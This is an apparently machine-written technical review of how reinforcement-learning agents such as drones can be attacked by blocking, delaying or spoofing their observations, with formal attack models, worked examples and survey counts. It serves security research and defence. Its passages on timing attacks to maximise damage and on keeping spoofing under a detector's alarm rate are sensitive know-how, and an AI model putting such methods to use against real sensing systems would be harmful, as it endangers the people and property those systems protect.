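# Attack and defence models for reinforcement learning with missing or inaccurate observations: what is known and what is open

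## How a reinforcement-learning agent depends on its observations

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers apply it to robots, vehicles, energy systems and computer networks. The agent has access to the world it acts on only through observations, which a sensor takes and a channel carries. An adversary who can block those observations or replace them with false ones can disable or misdirect the agent without altering its code. Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021) surveyed the field in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* and found that very few works had treated missing or inaccurate observations as a security problem.

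### The loop and its mathematics

At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, its true condition. The agent receives an observation of that state, picks an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, a number that scores the result. The environment then moves to a new state and the loop repeats.

A delivery drone, for example, might steer by satellite position and make one decision a second. Its state includes its position and speed, its observation is the position fix from the satellite receiver, and its action is a heading. It might receive a reward of 100 for landing on the right pad, −100 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

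The usual model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, write it as $(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,P,r)$, where $\mathcal S$ is the set of states, $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions, $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The drone's state therefore includes its speed, because position alone does not determine where the drone will be a second later.

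Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that an MDP allows a great deal of uncertainty about what an action will do but assumes the agent always knows its current state. Attacks on sensing break this assumption.

A policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns what the agent receives into an action, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. For the drone it amounts to a list of entries like "at this position and speed, head north". The return is the sum of rewards that a policy collects, with later rewards counting for less:

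$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t,\qquad 0<\gamma<1 .$$

Kaelbling and colleagues interpret the discount factor $\gamma$ as the chance that a run continues at each step, so the expected return equals the expected undiscounted total reward of such a run. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 100 for a landing 50 seconds away is worth $100\times0.99^{50}$, or about 61.

The Q-function gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

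$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s'),$$

where $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the expected return from $s'$ under $\pi$. An agent with good Q-values has an easy job. It looks up the current state and takes the action with the highest value.

A false observation does its damage in that lookup. Suppose the drone is flying north, 50 seconds from the pad, with a mast just to the right of its track. Flying straight on is worth 61. Bearing right commits the drone to a collision three seconds later and is worth about −97. Now shift the reported position 20 metres to the east. On the reported track the mast stands dead ahead, so the policy bears right, into the real mast. Every Q-value was correct; the agent used the row for a place where it wasn't. For a policy that always picks the same action in the same state, one false observation $\tilde s$ in place of $s$ costs

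$$Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))-Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(\tilde s)),$$

which comes to 158 here. Over an open field the same 20-metre shift might cause a three-second detour and cost about 2. These are invented numbers, but the formula is general, and it shows that the harm depends heavily on when the false observation arrives.

### Hidden states and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models imperfect sensors by adding to the MDP a set of observations and an observation kernel $O(o\mid s',a)$, the probability of receiving observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. For the drone, the kernel describes how position fixes scatter around the true position. The set of observations can also include "no fix", so the POMDP can model random loss of fixes without being extended.

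Memory now starts to matter. In an MDP, as Belomestny and colleagues note, a policy that uses the whole history can do no better than the best policy that uses only the current state. In a POMDP, a policy that maps only the latest observation to an action does the same thing in every place that looks the same, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". They have the agent keep a belief $b$ instead, a probability for each state given everything it has observed and done. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

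$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)} .$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the kernel reweights it by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. If the agent computes the belief correctly, nothing else in its history would help it act better.

One worked example is a row of four cells with the goal in the third. The three other cells look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that would leave the row stays put. The agent starts with belief $(0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333)$ and moves east. The prediction step alone gives $(0.067, 0.300, 0.333, 0.300)$. If the agent then observes that it is not at the goal, the third entry drops to zero and the others are rescaled to sum to one, which gives $(0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450)$.

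Kaelbling and colleagues consider only observations that arrive untampered, but the same arithmetic covers missing and falsified ones. When an observation is lost by pure chance, the agent has only its prediction, which gives a one in three probability of being at the goal. When the agent is at the goal and an adversary sends a false "not the goal", the belief is again $(0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450)$, with zero probability on the cell where the agent actually is. An adversary could also block the observation only when the agent is at the goal. A missing observation would then prove that the agent is there, but an agent that assumes random loss would still put the probability at one in three. In both attacks, the belief is wrong because the agent updates it with the wrong kernel.

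Computing exact beliefs usually takes too much computation to be practical. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview of the field, describes computing the belief and the optimal policy from it as "wildly intractable". Designers usually choose a less demanding method, such as feeding the policy its last few observations and actions, or using a recurrent neural network, which carries a learned summary of the past from step to step.

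### From sensor to policy

In a working system, an observation passes through several stages, and something can go wrong at each. The formulas omit these stages and treat the observation as a single symbol.

Observations can go missing or become inaccurate at the sensor. A drone's satellite positioning receiver may get no fix when tall buildings block the satellites or when it has just restarted, and reflections off walls can shift the position it reports by many metres. Adversaries can also interfere with the sensor. *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) mentions both an autonomous vehicle's camera blinded by a laser and a camera with dirt on its lens. The policy may receive much the same useless image in both cases.

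If the drone's policy runs on a computer on the ground, each position fix must next travel there over a radio link. Interference, shared channels and changing traffic can cause messages to get lost or arrive at irregular intervals. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) describes this as ordinary network behaviour and models a constant delay of $\tau$ steps as $o_t=s_{t-\tau}$. At 15 metres a second, a delay of two steps means that the drone steers using a position 30 metres behind its current one. An adversary on the link can delay messages, drop them or change their contents.

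Preprocessing software filters the raw readings, rescales them, combines data from several sensors and gives the policy a fixed-length list of numbers. A smoothing filter adds delay, an outlier check can discard a correct reading, and a calibration error can shift every reading. Because the list has a fixed length, the software must supply a value even when a reading is missing, and repeating the last value is an obvious choice. The missing observation then becomes an inaccurate one, and the policy can't detect this unless the designer also supplies a timestamp or a flag.

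The last step is passing the numbers to the policy. They can still arrive after the agent had to act, or not arrive at all if the program that passes them on has crashed. Anyone with access to the computer running that program can also change them in memory.

### Blocking and falsifying

A denial-of-service (DoS) attack stops observations from reaching the agent or delays them. The glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)* from NIST, the US standards institute, covers both blocked access and delays to time-critical operations. "Time-critical" may mean milliseconds or hours, depending on the service, and for the drone near the mast it means a second or two.

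Jamming is denial of service on a radio link. Spoofing gives the agent a false observation that appears genuine. *GNSS Interference in Rotorcraft Operations*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes jamming as deliberate radio interference that keeps satellite-navigation receivers from locking onto the satellites, and spoofing as the broadcast of counterfeit signals that mislead receivers about position and time. According to a joint announcement by EASA and the air-traffic organisation EUROCONTROL (EASA, 2026), interference with satellite navigation has become a regular occurrence, particularly at the edge of conflict zones.

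Security engineers often use "spoofing" more narrowly. Huang and colleagues use it to mean impersonating another device or user, and call changing the contents of a message "false data injection". The broad sense of spoofing covers both, and the distinction hardly matters for the policy because either attack puts a false number in the same part of its input. In Huang and colleagues' model of a sensing attack, the adversary chooses a map $K$ that assigns to each true state $s$ a probability distribution over the states the agent will observe instead.

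Blocking and falsifying observations also differ in how easily the victim notices them. An EASA safety bulletin tells flight crews that the effects of jamming are typically immediate and noticeable, while spoofing may take longer to detect and so poses the greater risk. That advice is for human pilots who have other instruments. Jamming is much harder to notice when a policy's software fills every gap with the last value received, so the policy may not detect it either.

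### Faults and attacks

Anything an adversary does to an observation can also happen by accident. ATIS's telecommunications glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)* includes a note that the causes may be accidental or malicious. The difference is that an adversary chooses when the disruption happens.

Suppose the drone loses one fix in ten at random and hits the mast only if it loses five particular fixes in a row. Random losses will then cause a collision once in 100,000 passes on average. An adversary who knows which five fixes matter and can block them will cause a collision on every pass, and the total share of fixes lost over a long flight may still look normal.

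Treating losses as independent is a simplification. Satellite reception fails between tall buildings, where a drone most needs it, so faults can depend on the state and come in bursts. But this dependence is a fixed feature of the environment, so it belongs in the observation kernel even if it is hard to model. The agent can encounter it in training and learn to slow down between tall buildings. Huang and colleagues note that the adversary's map $K$ resembles an observation kernel, except that it is designed to mislead the agent.

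The two cases therefore call for different measures of success. Write $J(\pi,O)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under kernel $O$. Against faults, a designer wants this average to be high for the kernel that the environment really has. Against attacks the relevant figure is

$$\min_{K\in\mathcal K}J(\pi,K),$$

where $\mathcal K$ contains every kernel within the adversary's knowledge and budget. If random loss is one of the adversary's options, this minimum can never exceed the average under random loss. So a drone that copes well with random dropouts has only shown an upper limit on how well it would do against an adversary, and the true figure could lie far below it.

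### Training, testing and execution

Huang and colleagues divide the life cycle of a reinforcement-learning system into three phases. In training, the agent gathers experience from the real environment or a simulator and improves its policy. In testing, its designers measure how well the policy performs. In execution, they put it to use. An adversary can attack sensing in any phase, and what the attack harms depends on the phase.

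During training the victim is the learned policy. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows how. After each step it corrects one entry in its table of Q-values:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\big[r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')-Q(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The agent fills in both $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ from its observations. If the drone hits the mast while its reported position is 20 metres off, the update records the −100 against an empty patch of air, and the mast's real location keeps its good score. That error stays in the table after the adversary has gone. The reward can go wrong as well: Huang and Zhu give the case of a vehicle that computes its reward from its satellite-measured distance to the destination, so that one false position corrupts both signals. Training in a simulator avoids much of this, because a simulator can easily guarantee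 accurate feedback. A policy from a perfect simulator, though, has no practice with missing fixes.

Missing or inaccurate observations during testing leave the policy unchanged but distort the estimate of its performance. False position fixes could make the drone appear to land on the pad when it landed beside it, and the operator would then release a policy that does not work. Blocked observations can also make a sound policy look poor, so that its designers discard it.

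An attack during execution harms the agent's behaviour while it is operating. The drone near the mast, for example, has a sound policy and accurate test results, but it crashes because of the false position fixes it receives over a few seconds. If the agent has stopped learning, the attack leaves its policy unchanged, and a drone that survives flies normally once it receives accurate fixes again. Some agents keep learning while in use, so an attack during execution is also an attack on their training, and the false observations continue to affect the policy after the flight.

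## Why sensing faults were studied more than sensing attacks

By 2021 researchers had begun to study accidental sensing faults. Work on agents that receive every observation after a fixed delay dates back to 2003. Huang and colleagues mention that work in their survey and note that the few papers they knew of on missing or noisy signals aimed at robustness rather than security.

### The 2021 claim and the questions it left

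In a passage on attacks against sensing, Huang and colleagues call reinforcement learning an easy target for jamming and spoofing and warn that the losses could be heavy. They report that "very few works" had studied missing or inaccurate observations from a security perspective, so they considered attack models and defences still open for both jamming and spoofing.

The survey makes a broader claim in its conclusion than in its introduction. The introduction criticises the lack of work on jamming in particular, because most of the papers reviewed studied attacks that falsify signals and few studied attacks that block them. The conclusion reports "almost no works" on sensing attacks of any kind. The narrower claim about jamming is better supported.

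They leave these questions for other researchers:

- When and where should an attacker jam to do the most damage?
- Can an attacker teach the agent a harmful policy by jamming alone? Such an attacker can remove experience from the agent's training but can't invent any.
- How should a spoofer design the map $K$ from true states to false observations?
- Can designers make a learning algorithm less sensitive to missing observations, or have the agent predict them?
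- What do denial-of-service attacks do to the algorithms already in use?

For attacks on rewards, Huang and colleagues specify what the attacker knows, can change and wants, and they quote theorems. For sensing attacks, they give only $K$, with no limit on it. An attacker with an unlimited $K$ could show the drone any position at any time, so there is little to study about how to design $K$ until someone limits it.

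### How the claim fits its date

The claim was too strong for inaccurate observations when it appeared. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) dates the first attacks on reinforcement learning to 2017. Its attack tables list nine works from 2017 to 2020 in which the attacker changes the agent's observations. That figure counts each work once and excludes those in which the attacker changes the state or the environment instead.

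A formal model of sensing attacks also existed. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues that put an adversary between the true state and the agent and analysed which policies are then optimal. This is close to the work proposed in the 2021 survey with its map $K$. Huang and colleagues themselves cite an example of a sensing attack, in which self-driving vehicles in a platoon collide because someone has manipulated their measurements.

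There is a partial defence of the claim. As Demontis and colleagues note, attackers in this literature often change a signal only slightly, within a fixed bound, so that the change is hard to detect. In terms of the map, such an attacker must satisfy

$$K(\tilde s\mid s)=0\quad\text{whenever}\quad \lVert \tilde s-s\rVert>\varepsilon,$$

where $\tilde s$ is the false state, $s$ the true one and $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed. A spoofed satellite fix need not obey any such limit. It can put the drone in the next town. Much of the work before 2021 therefore dealt with a special case of spoofing, though it was certainly work on inaccurate observations from a security perspective.

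The claim was much closer to the truth for missing observations. Demontis and colleagues categorise more than 50 papers on attacks and defences, and their notation has symbols for changing a signal and monitoring it, but none for withholding it. They use "denial-of-service" for attacks that corrupt the training data until the agent can't learn its task, so a search for the term will find attacks in which every signal arrives.

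The 2021 survey itself contains the nearest thing to an exception. Huang and colleagues describe work by Lancewicki and colleagues in which an attacker chooses how many episodes pass before the learner receives the costs and state observations. For missing observations, "very few" was therefore more accurate than "none" would have been.

### What later surveys include

Demontis and colleagues sort attacks by the harm they do, and then by whether the system has one agent or several. An integrity attack makes the agent misbehave on particular inputs while it otherwise works normally, an availability attack stops the system from doing its job, and a privacy attack extracts information about the policy or its training data. Blocked observations would fit under availability, but the availability attacks they describe all interfere with training.

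Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) divide the field by the parts of the Markov decision process: state and action, environment, and reward. They summarise 16 works of security research and describe none as blocking or delaying a signal. They say that almost all the papers on states and actions add perturbations, which are small deliberate changes to a value.

In October 2025, Wu and colleagues used a similar division into state, action, reward and model, where "model" means the policy's own network and parameters. Their survey lists 24 works as attacks. The table below sorts them by what the attacker mainly does, based on the survey's descriptions rather than the works themselves.

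| What the attacker does | Number of works |
|---|---:|
| Changes the values of observations | 11 |
| Changes the environment or plants triggers in it | 4 |
| Changes the values of rewards | 3 |
| Changes actions | 2 |
| Copies the policy | 2 |
| Delays or omits rewards | 1 |
| Blocks or delays observations | 0 |
| Nothing (the work is not an attack) | 1 |

In total, 16 works concern altered observations, rewards or actions, one concerns signals that arrive late or not at all, and none concerns late or missing observations. Wu and colleagues mark 14 works as attacks on the state, but their heading also covers changes to the environment and one method of copying a policy. Another reader might move a work or two between the top rows, but no description would justify moving one into the row for blocked observations.

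The one attack on timing, by Sarkar and colleagues, targets rewards. As Wu and colleagues summarise it, the attacker delays rewards at random or omits selected ones, and an agent learning Atari video games ends up playing at close to a random level. In a targeted version, the attacker induced its chosen action in 75% of the states it targeted. Timestamps did not fully solve the problem, since an attacker could still slow learning considerably. This is relevant to whether jamming alone can teach a harmful policy, but it doesn't settle the question, because the agent still received its observations of the state as usual.

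The defences show the same pattern. Wu and colleagues list 28 in a table and describe none as a defence against missing observations. They mention sensor spoofing only when discussing hardware security as a topic for future research.

The zero in this table shows that, four years after the 2021 survey, Wu and colleagues set out to map the whole field and did not treat blocked observations as one of its topics. It does not prove that nobody had worked on them, because the survey was meant to cover representative papers, and the count would miss a paper that blacked out observations in a side experiment. The survey also shows signs of haste: it lists as an attack a method for helping agents learn from sparse rewards, and Wu and colleagues write that they know of no comprehensive review of attacks on deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks), although both earlier surveys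 cover much of that subject.

### Attacks borrowed from classifiers

The best-documented explanation is that researchers adapted attacks on reinforcement learning from attacks on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Demontis and colleagues trace this attack by attack:

| Attack on classifiers | Year | Counterpart in reinforcement learning | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting an input that the classifier gets wrong, such as a spam email that passes as legitimate | 2004–2005 | Crafting an input that makes a trained agent misbehave | 2017 |
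| Corrupting training data so that the classifier can't learn | 2012 | Interfering with training so that the agent can't learn its task | 2017 |
| Training in a hidden trigger that causes errors | 2017 | Training in a hidden trigger that changes behaviour | 2020 |
| Copying the classifier | 2016 | Copying the policy | 2021 |

Every attack in the left-hand column changes or monitors something, so a researcher looking there for ideas would not have found blocking.

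The methods for attacking images don't carry over easily to missing observations either. With an image, an attacker can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the network's output and then change every pixel in the harmful direction. A missing observation has no pixels to change, so the attacker has to choose which observations to remove, which is a scheduling problem that calls for different tools. If the drone receives 50 fixes on a flight and the attacker can block five, there are 2,118,760 possible choices.

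The borrowing is documented, but its role in the neglect of blocking is an inference. This explanation fits the counts better than the others below because it accounts for both the many papers on altered signals and the lack of papers on absent ones. Demontis and colleagues also mention a 2021 attack that makes a classifier respond late, and suggest trying it on reinforcement learning. This supports the same explanation, because even that attack works by feeding the system a specially crafted input.

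### Simulators that deliver every reading

Researchers mostly test attacks in simulators. Nine of the 24 works that Wu and colleagues list used Atari games, and others used grid worlds or simulated robots. Lei and colleagues recommend such environments for comparing methods unless a study needs a special application. These simulators normally return a complete observation at every step, so researchers don't have to decide what the agent should do without one.

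Demontis and colleagues found six attacks that researchers had evaluated on driving tasks, none of them on a real vehicle. They suggest that cost may be one reason, since an autonomous car usually costs more than $20,000. Only two of the attacks involved something an attacker could plausibly do on a road, such as painting lines on it.

The use of simulators is well documented, but the idea that it caused the gap is a fairly weak inference. A researcher can make a simulator drop observations with a few lines of code. Simulators don't produce adversarial perturbations by themselves either, and researchers readily added those. At most, working in simulation meant that researchers did not run into missing observations by accident, whereas someone testing a real drone would soon have encountered them, even without an adversary.

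### Denial of service in control theory

Control theory is the study of how to steer a physical system by measuring and correcting it. Huang and colleagues describe attacks on the sensors and communication channels of control systems as well studied. They contrast the "vast literature" on the security of these systems and connected devices with how little anyone knew about the security of reinforcement learning.

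In classical control, experts build a mathematical model of the system and then design a controller from it. When measurements are missing, an engineer can use the model to calculate how quickly errors in its estimates grow. For instance, an error that grows by 10% with each missed measurement will have more than doubled after eight. Control theorists can use such figures to work out how much denial of service a given controller will tolerate. An agent that has learned its policy by trial and error may have no such model.

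Training is another difference between reinforcement learning and ordinary control. Huang and colleagues compare only attacks during execution to attacks on ordinary control systems. A controller designed without training can't learn a harmful policy from jamming, so control theorists had no reason to study that risk.

The existing control literature may have drawn attention away from learned policies. This is a reasonable inference rather than a documented fact. Huang and colleagues call on "the learning community and the control community" to narrow the gaps between them, which suggests two groups with different habits. When they suggest designing an agent that is less sensitive to missing observations, they cite work they had already listed under attacks on control systems.

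### Reinforcement learning as an anti-jamming tool

Communications researchers know a great deal about jamming, and many use reinforcement learning, usually to evade the jammer. Huang and colleagues describe wireless devices that learn to change their routes, channels or access points when a jammer interferes, and others that lure the jammer into attacking a fake route.

In a simple version, the agent is a radio with three channels. It observes which channel the jammer hit last, chooses the channel to use next, and receives a reward of 1 if the message gets through and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the jammer moves through the channels in a fixed order. A radio that picks channels at random loses a third of its messages. One that has learned the order loses none, because it can always choose a channel the jammer won't hit next.

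The jammer in this problem blocks messages, but the agent still receives its observations. The agent needs to know which channel the jammer hit, because it learns from that. By contrast, the drone's jammer removes the position fixes that the steering policy relies on. An anti-jamming radio could protect the drone indirectly by keeping the link open, but the steering policy would still need a way to act when the radio failed.

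Lei and colleagues observe that several earlier surveys on communications and connected devices cover applications of reinforcement learning, including its use for defence, but that very few cover the security of reinforcement learning itself. Most of the 2021 survey is itself about using reinforcement learning for defence, with separate sections on denial of service and spoofing. Success in this role may have kept researchers from considering that the agent could be attacked, though this too is an inference.

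Even when communications researchers treat the agent as the victim of an attack, they may not consider blocking its observations. Wu and colleagues describe a system by Loevenich and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning to manage traffic in tactical mobile radio networks, where jamming seems the obvious threat. Its designers trained the agent on perturbed observations to prepare it for an adversary.

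## What an attack model has to specify

With a small addition, the map $K$ from the 2021 survey by Huang and colleagues covers both blocking an observation and falsifying one. Most researchers have treated these as separate problems.

### One map for both attacks

Besides the states that $K$ can already report, it gets one more possible outcome, the symbol $\varnothing$, which means "nothing received":

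$$K:\mathcal S\to\Delta(\mathcal S\cup\{\varnothing\}),$$

where $\Delta(\cdot)$ stands for all probability distributions over the set in brackets. $K(\varnothing\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent receives nothing in state $s$, and $K(\tilde s\mid s)$ is the probability that it receives $\tilde s$. A perfect sensor that nobody touches has $K(s\mid s)=1$. A jammer moves some of that probability to $\varnothing$, and a spoofer moves it to false states.

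Modelling delay requires one more extension. A late observation is an accurate observation of an earlier state, so the attacker's map has to depend on the history $h_t$, which contains the states, actions and observations so far. A constant delay of $\tau$ steps is $K_t(s_{t-\tau}\mid h_t)=1$. An attacker who can block only five fixes per flight also needs the history, at least to count the fixes already blocked.

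### How the map differs from a sensor's kernel

As long as $K$ stays fixed, it works like the observation kernel of a POMDP. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) describes the attacker by a similar map and cites a result from game theory that the defender faces an ordinary POMDP when the attack is fixed, even if it is randomised. A designer who knew $K$ could use it in the usual belief update.

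The trouble is that the designer doesn't know $K$, and the attacker can replace it. An attacker chooses $K$ for the harm it does to one particular policy, and can choose again when the designer changes that policy. The designer's problem is therefore

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{K\in\mathcal K}J(\pi,K),$$

where the attacker moves second. A policy that does well against last year's $K$ may do badly against the next one. Gupta and Yang (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*, put this contest into the training itself. They trained an attacker and a filter that tries to recover the true state, each against the other.

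Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) applies it to an attacker who uses the agent's past interactions. In security, it more often means an attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. An attack can be adaptive in one sense but not the other, and designers can only learn whether a defence will last by testing it against the second kind.

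### A two-state example

Suppose the state at each step is either left or right, drawn independently with equal probability. The agent earns 1 for the matching action and −1 for the other. When every observation is intact, the agent averages 1 per step.

An attacker now blocks 30% of the observations at random. The agent acts correctly on the other 70% and has to guess on the silent steps, which earns nothing on average:

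$$0.7\times1+0.3\times0=0.7 .$$

Suppose instead that the attacker swaps left and right in 30% of the reports, and the agent can't tell which. Each report is true with probability 0.7, so the agent should still follow it, and it averages

$$0.7\times1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4 .$$

Blocking a report lowers the agent's average reward by 1, and swapping it lowers the average by 2. The agent can tell when a report is blocked, so it guesses only on those steps. A swapped report looks like any other, so the agent acts on it and gets the wrong answer every time. Swaps do harm here only because the agent can't detect them. If someone flagged the swapped reports, the agent could reverse them and average a reward of 1 again.

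Swapping more reports can do less harm if the agent knows the share $q$ that the attacker swaps. Such an agent averages $|1-2q|$, compared with $1-q$ when the attacker blocks the same share. When half the reports are swapped, they are useless and the agent averages 0. Above one half, the agent does better by acting against every report, and if the attacker swaps them all, it averages 1, as it would with no attack.

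The figure of 0.4 also depends on the attacker's reports always being false. An attacker who can't read the original reports might overwrite 30% of them with coin tosses. Half of those would be true by luck, so only 15% of all reports would be false. The agent would then average $0.85-0.15=0.7$, so this spoofer would do no more harm than the jammer.

So far, the blocked steps have been chosen at random. An attacker who sees the state could instead block only when the state is "right". An agent that always goes left when it receives no observation would then be wrong on every blocked step and average 0.4. An agent that picks left or right with equal probability would still average 0.7, and one that has worked out the attacker's rule would go right on blocked steps and average 1.

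Choosing which steps to attack by their value does much more harm than choosing them at random. Suppose the reward is ±0.5 on nine steps in ten and ±5.5 on one in ten, so that a perfect agent still averages 1. Random attacks on 30% of steps still reduce the average to 0.7 with blocking and 0.4 with swapping. If the attacker instead targets every high-stakes step and uses the rest of the 30% on low-stakes ones, blocking reduces the average to 0.35, and swapping reduces it to −0.3 if the agent keeps trusting the reports.

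But an agent that can see the stakes and knows the attacker's plan will reverse every report on a high-stakes step, and averages 0.8. The attacker's best response is to swap only half of the high-stakes reports and use the remaining swaps on low-stakes steps, which limits the agent's average to 0.2. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, which no fixed observation kernel can represent.

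### Goal, knowledge and powers

Huang and Zhu say that an attack model must specify the attacker's objective, available actions and information. They define an attack strategy as a map from information to actions. In terms of $K$, the information determines what the map may depend on, and the actions determine what it may change.

The simplest goal for an attacker is to lower the agent's return, since any bad action will help. Steering the agent to a particular state is harder. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) describes an attack by Lin and colleagues that tried to do this in five Atari games. It succeeded about 70% of the time in three of them, but failed in the other two because the attacker's model could not predict the randomly moving enemies. Steering the agent to a target state therefore requires knowledge of the environment that lowering its return may not. A third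 goal is to make the agent adopt a policy the attacker has chosen. This goal matters most during training.

An attacker can also combine goals. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker tries to raise a separate safety cost while leaving the reward nearly unchanged. A drone under this attack would still land on the right pad but might pass too close to people on the way, and an operator who watched only the reward would not notice.

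An attacker may know the policy, how the environment behaves, or what is happening at the moment. These kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse, but each is useful without the others. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the policy in full, including the weights of its neural network, and in a black-box attack the attacker doesn't. *CIVA* (2026), which studies agents that act from images, assumes a white-box attacker but lets it use only current and past observations and requires it to finish each alteration before the next step. Without these limits, an attacker in a simulation could use images that don't exist yet.

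Attackers can succeed with far less information than the victim network's weights. In Behzadan and Munir's experiments, more than 70% of the alterations designed for one network also worked on another trained for the same game. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) gives the attacker only recordings of the task done safely, which need not come from the victim. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes an attacker who does not need to know exactly how the environment behaves. This attacker picks one random relabelling of the states and applies it to every observation during training.

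An attack model has to specify which sensors the attacker can alter, at which steps, and by how much. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), a robot has a camera and other sensors such as a laser rangefinder, and the attacker can alter only the images. Gupta and Yang let their attacker alter one of five readings from a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart. The attacker could shift that reading by at most the equivalent of about 0.9 degrees of tilt, but after about 1,900 practice episodes it had learned to ruin the controller's performance when no filter was in place.

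A limit on the size of each change does not fully describe an attack. *CIVA* allows a change of at most 24 in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, but the images contain 12,288 such values and the attacker can change all of them at once. The limit also doesn't specify how an attacker would gain access to the images.

### Budget and secrecy

A budget limits the attack as a whole. Behzadan and Munir mention caps on how many pixels the attacker may alter in a frame and how often it may alter a frame. *CIVA* also limits the computation per frame. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* uses a soft budget, which the attacker may exceed for a penalty.

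The share of steps under attack is an incomplete budget, because it ignores how they are grouped. Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, describe an attack by its pattern in time alone. At each step a quiet period continues with probability $m$, and an attack ends with probability $n$. The long-run share of steps under attack is

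$$\frac{1-m}{1-m+n}.$$

With $m=n=0.7$, 30% of steps are attacked and an attack lasts 1.4 steps on average. With $m=0.97$ and $n=0.07$, the share is still 30%, but an attack lasts about 14 steps on average. The drone that hits the mast if it loses five particular fixes in a row would crash on 0.2% of passes under the short attacks and 22% under the long ones, even though neither kind is aimed at the mast.

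Secrecy is the component that researchers define least consistently. *CIVA* treats an attack as stealthy if the altered image looks normal, and *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does so if the reward holds up. Huang and Zhu, writing about falsified costs, call an attack stealthy if it always gives the same false cost for the same transition. An attack could satisfy any one of these definitions and fail the other two. A stricter requirement names a detector and limits how often it raises the alarm. The attacker's whole problem, for the goal of a low return, is then

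$$\min_{K}\ J(\pi,K)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big]\le B,\qquad \Pr(\text{alarm})\le\alpha,$$

where $c_t$ is what the attacker spends at step $t$, $B$ is the budget and $\alpha$ is the acceptable risk of detection. $K$ may use only the attacker's information and change only the sensors within reach.

A jammer cannot hide missing observations from an agent that records them, so for a jammer secrecy means trying to make the losses look like ordinary bad reception. This limits how many observations it can block and in what pattern. For example, a run of blocked fixes just before every mast would soon look suspicious.

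### The attacker who sees the true state

Writing the map as $K(\cdot\mid s)$ makes the large assumption that the attacker's choice can depend on the true state $s$. Belaire and colleagues state this explicitly; their attacker sees the whole state, while the defender sees only the altered version. Gupta and Yang also give their attacker the true state. This is easy in a simulator, where the state is a variable in the same program. Outside a simulator, an attacker would need to sense the drone's state better than the drone itself does.

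*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls access to states, actions and rewards "easily satisfied in the real world" because attackers can typically obtain them, and cites earlier papers. That is hard to accept as a general rule. Someone with access to the computer that runs the policy might read all three, but someone interfering with a radio link from outside would normally have to estimate them.

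*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defends the same assumption better, by presenting the all-seeing attacker as an auditing tool that can expose weaknesses a milder test would miss. Extra knowledge only enlarges the set $\mathcal K$ of possible attacks, so a guarantee that holds against an attacker who sees everything also holds against one who sees less but has the same powers and budget. However, if an all-seeing attacker crashes the drone in simulation, that does not show that a realistic attacker could.

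A more defensible model replaces the state with whatever the attacker can measure. For a noisy sensor that gives a reading $o$, an attacker on the link has a map $K(\cdot\mid o)$ and knows no more about the state than the reading reveals. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies this attacker and a weaker one who can alter readings without seeing them. The paper compares its attacks with eight earlier ones on teams of agents. Three of the eight do not assume access to the policy, but all eight assume the attacker sees the agents' observations.

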